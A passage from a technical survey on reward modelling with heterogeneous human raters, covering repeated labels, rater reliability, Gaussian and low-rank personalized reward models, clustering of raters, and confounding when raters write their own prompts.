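- the share A of judgments with no strict preference, whether because of a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare the responses.

If raters without a preference toss a fair coin when the form forces them to choose, the first response wins a share (1 + m̄)/2 of the labels. Unlimited anonymous labels therefore identify m̄ and nothing else. V and A can take any non-negative values that satisfy

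A ≤ 1 − |m̄| and V ≤ 1 − A − m̄².

A win rate of 70%, for instance, gives m̄ = 0.4. This could mean that 70% of raters firmly prefer the first response and 30% firmly prefer the second, or that 40% firmly prefer the first and the other 60% choose by coin toss. Giving everyone the first response would disappoint 30% of users in the former case and nobody in the latter.

Repeated labels from the same rater, which can also help to rank options by average utility, identify V with only two labels each. Let Y and Y′ be a rater's two labels, with +1 for the first response and −1 for the second. If the labels are independent given the rater, the average of YY′ for rater i is mᵢ². Across all raters,

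Cov(Y, Y′) = E[mᵢ²] − m̄² = V.

The same result can be stated in terms of disagreement rates. Two different raters disagree with probability (1 − m̄²)/2, and one rater asked twice gives different answers with probability (1 − E[mᵢ²])/2. The first rate exceeds the second by V/2.

Suppose raters split into two equal camps, and each rater chooses their own camp's side 88.1% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. The leans are +0.762 and −0.762, so their mean m̄ is 0 and their variance V is 0.58. Two different raters chosen at random disagree 50% of the time, while the same rater asked the same question twice gives different answers 2 · 0.881 · 0.119 = 21% of the time. The difference is 29 percentage points, or half of V.

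Torn raters and raters with no preference both answer at random each time, so repeating a question doesn't separate them. Letting raters abstain does separate them, because A is then the share who abstain. The abstention data also give m̄, which is the share who choose the first response minus the share who choose the second, but they contain no information about V.

| Population | First response wins | Same rater answers differently | Raters abstain if allowed |
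|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Everyone torn | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In practice, a torn rater may well tick "about the same", so the last two rows will be harder to tell apart than the model implies. Different patterns of disagreement can also give the same V. If 58% of raters are completely firm, split evenly between the two sides, and 42% answer at random, the rates are again 50% and 21%. Distinguishing this population from the two camps would take more repeats. With four labels from each rater, all four would match for 60% of raters in the two camps and 63% in this population.

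The fair-coin assumption matters too. Suppose instead that raters without a preference pick the longer response with probability λ. Saravanan and colleagues show that forced choices then identify m̄ + (2λ − 1)A, where m̄ now measures the average lean towards the longer response. If 40% of judgments involve no preference and λ is 70%, the longer response's win rate is 8 percentage points higher than it would be with a fair coin. Unless λ is 50%, even a developer who knows λ cannot recover m̄ from forced choices alone. Allowing abstention removes this problem because raters without a preference no longer have to pick a response.

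### How many labels this takes

Saravanan and colleagues consider a platform that must decide what to do about each comparison. It collects more information if A is above some threshold, personalises if only V is above its threshold, and otherwise treats the disagreement as noise. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold, Q the number of comparisons, and δ the acceptable probability of making any wrong decision. The following numbers are sufficient for each comparison:

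- (128/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ) anonymous labels;
- (32/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ) pairs of repeated labels;
- (2/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ) labels with an option to abstain.

For a single comparison with Γ = 0.13 and δ = 5%, the worst-case guarantees require about 36,000 anonymous labels, 9,100 repeated pairs and 570 labels with an option to abstain. In simulations with the same Γ, the decisions were already reliable with 512 anonymous labels and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds.

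Even 64 is far more than the three to five labels per comparison that HelpSteer3-Preference collected. The usual estimate of V also subtracts the square of the estimated average lean, so with n anonymous labels it is too low by (1 − m̄²)/n on average. With five labels and an even split, it is too low by 0.2, although a simple correction removes this bias.

Estimating the average V over many comparisons takes far fewer labels per comparison, because disagreement rates can be averaged. Suppose two raters label each of 1,000 comparisons, and one of them labels it again later. The difference between the raters' disagreement rate with each other and the one rater's disagreement rate with their own earlier labels would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The platform would learn how much lasting disagreement its medical questions produce on average, though not which questions produce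 it.

### Whether repeated labels are independent

All of this assumes that a rater's second answer is a fresh draw from the same probabilities. Memory breaks this assumption. If a rater simply repeats the first answer with probability κ, the covariance becomes

κ(1 − m̄²) + (1 − κ)V.

When everyone is torn, V is zero, but κ = 0.58 produces a covariance of 0.58, the same as with the two firm camps. A longer delay reduces memory but gives people more time to change their minds, which lowers the covariance. If self-disagreement keeps rising as the delay grows, the developer should suspect that raters are forgetting their earlier answers or changing their minds.

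Display order can cause a similar error. If the order varies between raters but stays the same whenever a rater sees a pair again, raters who always pick the response on the left will look like two groups with firm, opposing preferences. Drawing a new random order for every repeat prevents this.

There is little direct evidence about repeated preference comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot responses to a question they had asked in the past. Only one response drew on stored information about them. Ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had originally called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If the other 32% were all reversals, raters would produce the same 68%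 rate by answering independently each time and picking their preferred response 80% of the time.

The standard error is about 5 points, and probably larger because only ten people supplied the labels. The study also can't show how much of the disagreement between raters is lasting, because each person judged responses to their own questions and no two people saw the same pair. It does show that abstention matters, since 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks (18%) were ties, even though the team had selected pairs with substantial differences.

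Other work suggests that raters remember little of what they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two responses and then explain their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. People missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

Wu concludes that preferences are partly constructed while people are answering. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the page showed only one response and the texts were unfamiliar, so people may have had a real preference and forgotten which text it was for. Such forgetting helps repeat designs, since someone who can't recognise their choice on the next page is unlikely to reproduce it from memory three days later. Earlier experiments that Wu cites are more worrying, because false feedback about a choice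 between faces influenced people's later choices. Asking raters to justify a label could similarly change the answer they give next time.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searches existing data for cases where one person rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such pairs (20%). One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, ratings of equivalent prompts with different wording differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

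These are ratings of single items, so the rates can't be carried over to comparisons. Someone who scores more generously on Tuesday than on Monday will look inconsistent, yet might make the same choice between two responses on both days. Still, the rates suggest that a single judgment is often a poor guide to how a person would answer next time.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13 points higher on average. They treat this as evidence that unstable answers bias the results towards permissiveness. But a rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so some of the correlation may come from the scale itself. Filtering could then remove raters with more permissive views along with careless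 ones.

Raters tend to agree with their own earlier labels more than with other raters' labels in studies that measure both. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence in the same texts at the start and end of a long project. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 between raters' earlier and later labels and about 0.32 between different raters, so some of the disagreement lasted. However, people worked faster by the end and may have become more skilled, so their probabilities of choosing each label may have changed.

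In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they repeated a rating after a delay and with the order reversed, every new score was within one point of the original, yet agreement between raters on overall similarity was only 0.37. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly attributes much of the disagreement in VariErr NLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, to stable tendencies of individual raters. None of these three tasks asks for a preference, and preferences could be either more or less stable.

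Language models used in place of human raters can also be unreliable. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), models played personas with different preferences and judged pairs of responses. Depending on the comparison, 16.5% to 36.3% of their judgments changed with the order of the responses. Rewording one persona's description raised this rate from 49% to 73% in one test.

### A reliability scale for each rater

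Most preference datasets have no repeats. The usual substitute is to assume that everyone shares one reward function and to estimate how closely each rater follows it. This idea goes back to a 1979 model by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene for clinicians who assess the same patients. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each patient has one true condition and each clinician has their own error rates. These rates can be estimated from the pattern of agreement between clinicians, even when the true conditions are unknown.

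A simple version has two possible conditions, and each clinician makes independent errors at the same rate for both. Let aⱼ be clinician j's probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. Clinicians j and k then agree with probability (1 + aⱼaₖ)/2. If three clinicians are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, their pairwise agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%. These rates fit only the true accuracies and a second set, 10%, 20% and 30%, which swaps each clinician's chances of being right and wrong. Assuming that clinicians do better than chance rules out the second set.

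For preference data, the corresponding model gives each rater a scale βⱼ:

P(rater j prefers y to y′) = σ(βⱼ · [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]).

A rater with βⱼ = 0 picks at random, and a rater with a high βⱼ nearly always picks the response with the higher reward. Developers can use estimates of βⱼ to decide which raters to ask.

The labels identify only the product of scale and reward. Doubling every βⱼ and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of both. A developer has to fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the average βⱼ to 1. This also fixes the sign, assuming raters are right more often than wrong.

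Even with that convention, comparing two raters requires a link between their labels. Suppose a clinician picks the technical response to a medical question 88% of the time, and a programmer picks the technical response to a coding question 73% of the time. The log odds are about 2 and 1. The clinician may be twice as reliable, or the reward gap may be twice as large on the medical question. If both had labelled the medical question and chosen the technical response at these rates, the reward gap would cancel and the ratio of their scales would be about 2.

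The link can also be indirect, through other raters and comparisons. A graph can represent these links by joining each rater to the comparisons they labelled, leaving out comparisons between equally good responses. If the graph splits into separate parts, each part has its own free scale, just as separate parts of a comparison graph have their own free constants. An assumption built into a shared reward model, such as that clarity has the same weight in both domains, can replace the missing links. Without such links or an assumption of this kind, a developer can't tell whether the raters of HelpSteer3-Preference's multilingual prompts were less decisive than the others or judged pairs that were closer in quality.

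A dataset with one or two labels per rater can't support a separate scale for each person. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, therefore predict the scale from traits such as age or education. Their formula is

scale(c) = ψ₀(c) + γ·ψ(c),

where c stands for the rater's traits, ψ₀ and ψ are known functions, and γ is a list of weights to estimate. The known part ψ₀ fixes the unit. If it were zero, multiplying γ by a constant and dividing the reward by the same constant would change nothing. The unit also remains free if ψ can reproduce ψ₀, as when both contain a constant term.

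This approach works only if traits predict reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained almost none of the variation in raters' inconsistency when rating harm. A trait such as medical training could still matter for medical questions, but this finding is a reason to check a trait against repeated labels before relying on it.

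### When a minority looks unreliable

The assumption of one shared reward is a more serious problem, because the model can only represent a rater who consistently wants something else as a bad judge. Suppose 70% of raters favour technical responses by 2 points and 30% favour plain ones by 2 points. The reliability model fits these data perfectly with a scale of 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, which means treating the minority as people who reliably pick the worse response. If the developer rules out negative scales, the minority gets a scale of zero and its labels have no influence on the reward.

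Asking each rater a few of the same questions twice would expose the mistake. Raters with a scale of zero should contradict themselves half the time, but these raters do so 21% of the time, the same as the majority. Before giving a rater's labels less weight, a developer should therefore check whether the rater is inconsistent or consistently disagrees with the majority.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) presents a Bayesian model for aggregating labels that uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data with such disagreement, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional methods. However, it requires information about the relevant backgrounds. If raters split into camps that don't match the recorded groups, the disagreement between them will probably still look like noise.

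### When reliability varies between comparisons

One scale per rater also implies that a person is equally reliable on every prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in their survey that the same rater may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies what happens if reliability can differ for every comparison. The model is

log odds = default + β · (reward gap),

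where β measures how much attention the difference receives and the default covers habits such as preferring a familiar format.

If the defaults are unrestricted, any rewards and any non-negative values of β fit the win rates exactly, because each default can be set to the log odds minus β times the reward gap. Even with all defaults fixed at zero, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair will fit. The labels then determine which of two compared responses is better when there is a clear majority, but not by how much.

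An even split is especially ambiguous, because the two responses may be equally good or one may contain a wrong dosage that hardly anyone notices. Xing calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". Asking the same raters again doesn't distinguish the two cases, since raters who miss the error will contradict themselves as often as raters who see two equally good responses. The developer has to change the task instead, by allowing more time, asking a pharmacist or marking the claims that need checking. Even when raters notice the error a little, collecting more labels under the same conditions is expensive. The number needed to find the better response grows as 1/β², where β is the raters' attention, so halving β quadruples the number of labels.

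Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when most raters choose the better option in every pair. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C, but only B's advantage over C is easy to see. Suppose A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. B's average win rate is then 64%, against 60% for A, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first if all pairs are equally common in the data.

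Xing reports cyclic patterns in Chatbot Arena votes that are too strong to be sampling noise and that no single reward function can reproduce. Such cycles could come from uneven attention or from raters with different preferences, and the cycles alone don't show which is responsible.

### Rewards with a learned variance

Some reward models represent disagreement directly by predicting two numbers for each response, a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. In these Gaussian reward models, the reward that a response receives on any occasion follows a normal distribution, and

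P(y beats y′ | x) = Φ([r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] / √[s(x, y)² + s(x, y′)²]),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. A Bradley–Terry model can only represent an even split as a small reward gap. A Gaussian model can also represent a near-even split as a large gap between two responses that divide opinion.

Preference labels can't distinguish a small lead with little spread from a larger lead with proportionally more spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying every mean reward r and every standard deviation s by the same positive constant leaves the likelihood unchanged. For example, a response wins 76% of the time if its mean reward is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 1, or if its mean reward is 3 higher and both standard deviations are 3. Since raters compare only responses to the same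 prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A high predicted s therefore doesn't show that a prompt is controversial.

The proposed solution is to add absolute judgments. Choose two quality thresholds t₁ < t₂, such as "acceptable" and "good", and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response reaches them. With zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ), the model implies zₖ = (r − tₖ)/s for each threshold. These are two equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

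s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s · z₁.

Set t₁ = 0 and t₂ = 1, and suppose 84% of raters find a response acceptable and 50% find it good. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so r = 1 and s = 1. If 69% find another response acceptable and 50% find it good, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 0, so r = 1 and s = 2. The two responses have the same average reward, but raters disagree more about the second.

The proof assumes that rewards are normally distributed and that thresholds mean the same to everybody. If some raters are stricter about what counts as good, their strictness will inflate s. The model has two free parameters, so two probabilities can't test it, and two firm camps would appear as one wide normal distribution. s also combines lasting disagreement with the noise in each person's answers, so a developer deciding whether to personalise would still need repeated labels.

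Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with several labels per comparison. Preference datasets rarely include absolute judgments, so they created the anchor labels by applying two cut-offs to scores from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek models acting as judges. The table gives accuracies for two of the datasets, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RewardBench and PPE-P are public benchmarks for reward models.

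| Training data and benchmark | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

Without anchors, the Gaussian model does no better overall than Bradley–Terry, as one would expect if the extra parameter is not identifiable. Anchors bring large gains on RewardBench but almost none on PPE-P, where the ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref still scores higher. The other two models did not use the DeepSeek scores, so some of the gain probably comes from imitating a capable judge rather than from identifying the variance.

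The estimated variance was still useful for choosing responses. When Fang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of several responses, subtracting a multiple of s from r produced picks that a separate, stronger reward model scored higher. But an anchor derived from one judge's score contains no information about how much people differ. Testing whether s measures human disagreement would require collecting the "acceptable" and "good" judgments from several human raters per response.

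## Estimating a separate reward for each rater

If a platform can link labels to the people who gave them, it can try to estimate a reward function for each rater. Hardly any rater gives enough labels to do this from their labels alone, so practical methods assume that raters have something in common and learn it from everyone's labels.

### One rater alone

Let rater i have a linear reward with weights ηᵢ. The condition on feature differences now applies to this rater's comparisons only, so ηᵢ is identifiable exactly when the matrix

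Σᵢ = E[z zᵀ | rater i]

has full rank. Each comparison adds at most one to the rank, so a reward with d features needs at least d comparisons, all varied enough to be linearly independent.

Liu and colleagues report that d is 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. At one minute each, 4,096 comparisons would take a person 68 hours. Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood would take even more comparisons, because when 4,096 differences are linearly independent, for any labels, even random ones, some set of weights reproduces them perfectly, and the likelihood has no finite maximum.

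One solution is to describe raters with far fewer features. *The Missing Coefficients* uses 16 to 29 fixed reward dimensions, starts from a prior over a person's weights and updates it with that person's labels. It then merges language models, each specialised in one dimension, according to the estimated weights. With 100 labelled comparisons from each simulated persona, the merged models beat an equal-weight merge in 64% to 92% of decided comparisons, depending on the task. In a separate simulation with 10 comparisons, its 90% intervals contained the true weight 89% of the time. But 10 comparisons can't span 16 dimensions, so the estimates depended heavily on the prior, and the simulation drew the true weights from that same prior.

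### Low-rank rewards

The alternative keeps all the features and learns from other raters which combinations of them matter. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, write the reward as

r(v, x, y) = vᵀ Θ φ(x, y),

where v lists known traits of the rater and Θ is a matrix with a row for each trait and a column for each feature. If v has a 1 in position i for rater i and zeros elsewhere, row i of Θ is simply ηᵢ.

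Assume that Θ has low rank k, so Θ = A Bᵀ, where A and B each have k columns. Every rater's reward is then a weighted sum of the same k reward functions. The columns of B define these shared rewards, and row i of A holds rater i's weights. With k = 1, raters can differ only in the scale or sign of one reward, as in the model of rater reliability.

For N raters, the low-rank model has (N + d)k − k² unknowns. The k² comes off because one can recombine the shared rewards and adjust everyone's weights to compensate. With 1,000 raters and 4,096 features, the numbers are:

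| Model | Unknowns | Unknowns per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for every rater | 4,096,000 | 4,096 |
| Rank 5 | 25,455 | 25 |
| Five clusters of raters | 20,480, plus each rater's cluster | about 20 |
| One reward for everyone | 4,096 | 4 |

Most of the unknowns in the rank-5 model belong to the shared rewards, so the number of unknowns per rater falls as the pool grows. With 100,000 raters, it would be only 5.2.

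Lee and colleagues estimate the model in four steps:

1. On part of the data, maximise the likelihood over A and B by alternating gradient steps, with a penalty that keeps the two matrices balanced.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to the estimated Θ to find the k most important directions among the traits and among the features.
3. Rotate the remaining data onto these directions and fit the weights again, leaving out the part of Θ that lies outside both sets of directions. That part is the product of two small errors, and dropping it leaves a convex problem with few unknowns.
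4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable weights in a confidence set.

With m traits and n labels, they bound the policy's shortfall in reward by a multiple of √(((m + d)k + log(1/δ))/n), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. Without the low-rank assumption, md replaces (m + d)k. For the 1,000 raters in the table, the same guarantee therefore needs about 160 times fewer labels with the assumption than without it, if the constants are equal.

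For identifiability, they assume that the second-moment matrix of all products of a trait and a feature difference has full rank. If each rater has their own row in Θ, this matrix splits into one block per rater, and each block is proportional to Σᵢ. The assumption therefore requires that every rater could receive comparisons spanning all the features, though no rater has to label enough comparisons to span them. Random assignment from a varied pool meets this requirement. The assumption is stronger than necessary, because once other raters have determined the shared rewards, rater i's comparisons only have to distinguish between k of them.

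A more serious difficulty is that the alternating steps need a starting estimate close to the truth. Lee and colleagues get this estimate from an unrestricted fit, which for 1,000 raters means estimating all 4,096,000 unknowns that the low rank was meant to avoid. Their simulations used a 20 × 29 matrix and at least 1,000 labels, so an unrestricted fit was feasible. The low-rank method had the smallest shortfall in these simulations, and its lead grew as more of the comparisons involved the same two options. The results don't show whether the method would work at the scale of a language model.

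### How many labels each rater must give

The theory of sharing a representation between raters in RLHF goes back to *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, by Park, Liu and colleagues (2024). They model rater i's reward as θᵢ · ψ(φ(x, y)), where ψ condenses the d features φ(x, y) into k numbers and θᵢ is a short list of k weights. They fit ψ and all the θᵢ jointly by maximum likelihood, then train a cautious policy for each rater. For a new rater, they freeze ψ and estimate only that rater's k weights.

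If each of N raters gives n labels, then apart from constants, the shortfall of a rater's policy is at most

C · √[k · L/(N · n) + (k + log N)/n].

Here L measures how flexible the class of reward functions is, and C measures how well the comparisons cover the benchmark policy's responses. For a linear ψ, L grows like dk + Nk, compared with Nd for separate fits. Additional raters help with learning ψ, but they don't reduce the k/n in the second term. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than order √(k/n). Halving that limit takes four times as many labels from each person, regardless of how many people are recruited.

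The upper bound requires every rater's true reward to have the assumed form and ψ to be unique up to a rotation. The feature covariances in the data must also be close to their true values, which for a linear ψ takes roughly as many comparisons as there are features. Finally, the raters must be diverse enough to span the shared space, meaning that the squared k-th singular value of the matrix with columns θᵢ must be at least of order N/k.

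Suppose k = 2 and there are 1,000 raters. If half have weights (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), both squared singular values are 500. If 990 raters have weights (1, 0) and ten have (1, 1), the squared singular values are about 1,000 and 9.9. In the second case, the second shared reward affects the labels of only ten raters, and the other 990 provide almost no help in learning it.

Metric-learning theory gives a harsher result for raters with few labels. In Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, each rater has an ideal item u and prefers whichever item is closer to it. All raters share a way of measuring distance, given by a matrix M. For items with feature vectors x and x′, the difference in squared distance from u is

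⟨xxᵀ − x′x′ᵀ, M⟩ + (x − x′) · v, with v = −2Mu,

where ⟨·, ·⟩ multiplies matching entries of two matrices and adds them up. Wang and colleagues prove that if every rater makes at most d comparisons and the items are in general position, the data reveal nothing about M. This is true even with infinitely many raters who report the exact difference instead of a choice. Each rater brings d unknowns in v, and d or fewer answers always leave enough freedom to adjust v to any M. In a rank-5 reward model, the same argument means that five exact answers or fewer from each rater fit almost any choice of shared rewards.

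That argument allows a rater's adjusted weights to depend on which comparisons the rater got. Random assignment rules this out because the distribution of preferences is then the same among raters who receive different sets of comparisons. In the low-rank model, take two randomly assigned comparisons with feature differences z and z′. If raters reported exact reward differences, the product of a rater's two answers would average zᵀ E[ηᵢηᵢᵀ] z′ over raters. Varying z and z′ reveals the matrix E[ηᵢηᵢᵀ], which determines the subspace that the raters share. Ordinary labels contain the same information when z and z′ are small, but with far more noise. Two labels per rater can therefore be enough to learn the shared subspace, though not any one rater's preferences. This no longer works if raters with different preferences choose different prompts.

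Structure among the items can also reduce the number of comparisons. Wang and colleagues show that if all items lie in an r-dimensional subspace, r + 1 exact answers per rater can determine distances within it, given at least r(r + 1)/2 raters. With enough such subspaces, one can assemble all of M. In simulations with ten features and 80 one-dimensional subspaces, two binary labels per rater gave good estimates. With 4,096 features, however, assembling M from one-dimensional subspaces would take about 8.4 million of them.

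### Clustering tracked raters

Training a language model for each person may be impractical even when personal weights are well estimated, so Park and colleagues also propose sorting raters into K clusters. They learn ψ as before, then look for the K weight vectors that maximize the likelihood of the labels when each rater is assigned to the cluster that fits them best. They then train one policy per cluster. Each rater belongs to only one cluster, whereas EM-DPO allows partial membership.

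Clustering is a special case of the low-rank model, since Θ has at most K different rows when there are K clusters. It requires fewer labels from each rater because a few can be enough to identify the rater's cluster. Suppose one cluster favours technical medical responses by 2 points and the other favours plain ones by 2 points. If both rewards are known, one label identifies the rater's cluster correctly 88% of the time, three labels 96% and five labels 99%.

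Clustering introduces bias, because raters in a cluster get the same reward even if they differ. The bound for clustering includes a term for how differently the members of a cluster label, and this term does not shrink as each rater gives more labels. Adding clusters reduces the term but leaves less data for each cluster. The rest of the bound falls only as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of labels per rater, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels from each rater. Park and colleagues attribute the slow rate mainly to a proof that has to cover every possible assignment of raters, so clustering may do better in practice than the bound suggests.

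### Results for new raters

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested a simple low-rank model on raters whose labels were not used to learn its shared part. They learned a matrix that turns 4,096 fixed features from an existing reward model into B shared rewards. Each rater has B non-negative weights on these rewards, and the weights sum to one. The loss averages over each rater's labels before summing over raters, so people with many labels do not dominate. For a new rater, they fit only the B weights. They chose B by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50.

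The table shows how often each model picked the response that new raters preferred, on comparisons outside the training data.

| Data | Labels per new rater | One shared reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 labels per training rater | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 labels per training rater | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PersonalLLM, simulated raters with very diverse preferences | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

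A gain of 10 points from four labels is surprisingly large. Four labels can't determine five free weights, and even 50 labels leave each weight with a standard error of at least 0.28 if the shared rewards are uncorrelated and vary by about 1 between responses. Two earlier methods for personal rewards scored 58% and 59% on PRISM's new raters, worse than the single shared reward.

Some of LoRe's advantage probably comes from a weak baseline. The 643 training raters in PRISM supplied about 2,500 labels in total, too few to determine even one reward with 4,096 weights. On the Reddit data, LoRe's lead also shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the training data grew by half, because the shared reward improved by 4.3 points and LoRe by only 0.5. Raters in that dataset gave about 4,000 labels each, and a baseline trained on all of those labels might narrow the gap further. But LoRe's accuracy for new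 raters rose steadily as they supplied more labels, so it does learn something about individuals. A useful further test would be to give every new rater the average weights and measure how much accuracy drops.

### Raters outside the shared subspace

A low-rank model can represent a rater only if their reward is a mix of the shared rewards. Suppose 1% of the platform's users rely on screen readers and strongly dislike tables, while nobody else minds them. If the shared rewards don't depend on whether a response contains a table, every mix of them gives the same score to two responses that differ only in whether they use one. More labels from these users can change their mix, but the model will still predict a 50% chance that they prefer the response without the table.

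Choosing the rank by cross-validation, as is usual, makes this failure likely. Adding a shared reward for tables might raise accuracy for these users from 50% to 88%, but even if every comparison involved a table, average accuracy over all raters would rise by less than 0.4 points. LoRe's results vary by about a point between random splits of the data, so cross-validation could easily miss the improvement. LoRe's weights also can't be negative, so if every shared reward favours detailed responses, someone who dislikes detail will get a reward that favours it too.

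*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) studies minority groups with few labels when the developer knows which group each rater belongs to. It compares its method with MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group and trains a policy to raise the reward of the worst-off group. SharedRep-RLHF keeps this objective but builds each group's reward from K shared ones. The paper's error bound shrinks with the number of labels from the group when the models are separate, and with the total number of labels when they are shared. For a group that supplies 1% of the labels, the shared bound is ten times tighter.

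This second bound can't hold in general, because it would apply even to a group with no labels, whose weights on the shared rewards could be anything. The lower bound of Park and colleagues implies that each group has to supply enough labels to estimate its own weights.

The two main experiments each used two simulated groups. The first task was to continue film reviews. The majority wanted concise text, and the minority wanted text that was mostly positive but also concise. The second task was to solve school mathematics problems. Both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority mainly wanted long, step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

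| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped at every proportion for reviews, but in mathematics it hurt once the minority supplied 15% of the data. Such harm is plausible when groups have nearly opposite tastes, although the separate models' scores vary too erratically to show at what proportion it begins. It is also unclear why sharing helped. With two groups and at least two shared rewards, each group can have a shared reward to itself, so sharing doesn't restrict the groups' rewards, and an exact fit would match the separate fits. The difference between the shared and separate models' results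 probably comes from how the networks were trained.

The first remedy for the users who dislike tables is to recruit more of them, or give their labels more weight, until the shared rewards include one for tables. A group with enough labels can have its own reward model, and the mathematics results suggest comparing that model with the shared one on the group's held-out labels instead of on the overall average. Training for the worst-off group does not correct a wrong estimate of what that group wants. It also requires comparing reward levels between groups, which preference labels do not identify.

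If nobody has recorded the relevant group, repeated labels can help to find it. If a rater gives the same answers when questions are repeated, but the model still predicts their choices no better than chance after many labels, the rater probably cares about something the shared rewards leave out.

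## Overlap when raters write their own prompts

Sharing a reward model between raters works best when raters with different tastes see the same mix of prompts. On many platforms they don't, because the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses to it. The traits that lead someone to ask certain questions may also affect which answers that person likes, which is a form of confounding between raters and prompts.

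Suppose that on the coding and medical platform, experts ask and label only medical questions, and lay people ask and label only coding questions. Experts prefer the more detailed response 80% of the time, and lay people do 30% of the time. The table shows three populations that would produce exactly these labels.

| Share preferring the detailed response | Experts, medical (observed) | Lay raters, coding (observed) | Lay raters, medical | Experts, coding |
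|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the topic matters | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Only the rater matters | 80% | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Both matter | 80% | 30% | 5% | 60% |

The lay win rate on medical questions could be anything from 0% to 100%, because no lay rater has labelled one. Recording who is an expert doesn't help, since "expert" and "medical" always occur together. A logistic model with one weight for each and a small penalty on squared weights predicts that lay raters prefer the detailed medical response 57% of the time, but only because the penalty splits the observed difference evenly between the two weights.

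### How far raters sort themselves by prompt

Complete separation is an extreme case. The 1,500 raters in PRISM wrote their own prompts, and Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested whether raters' identity predicts their choice of topic. They sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and regressed each topic on gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth. They found that 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 1% level, about eleven times as many as expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region.

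Even so, different people often asked about the same things. Among clusters of very similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. One cluster, on whether God exists, included prompts from seven religious and seven irreligious raters. Raters also disagreed about responses to the same prompt, so differences in topic do not explain all the differences in preference.

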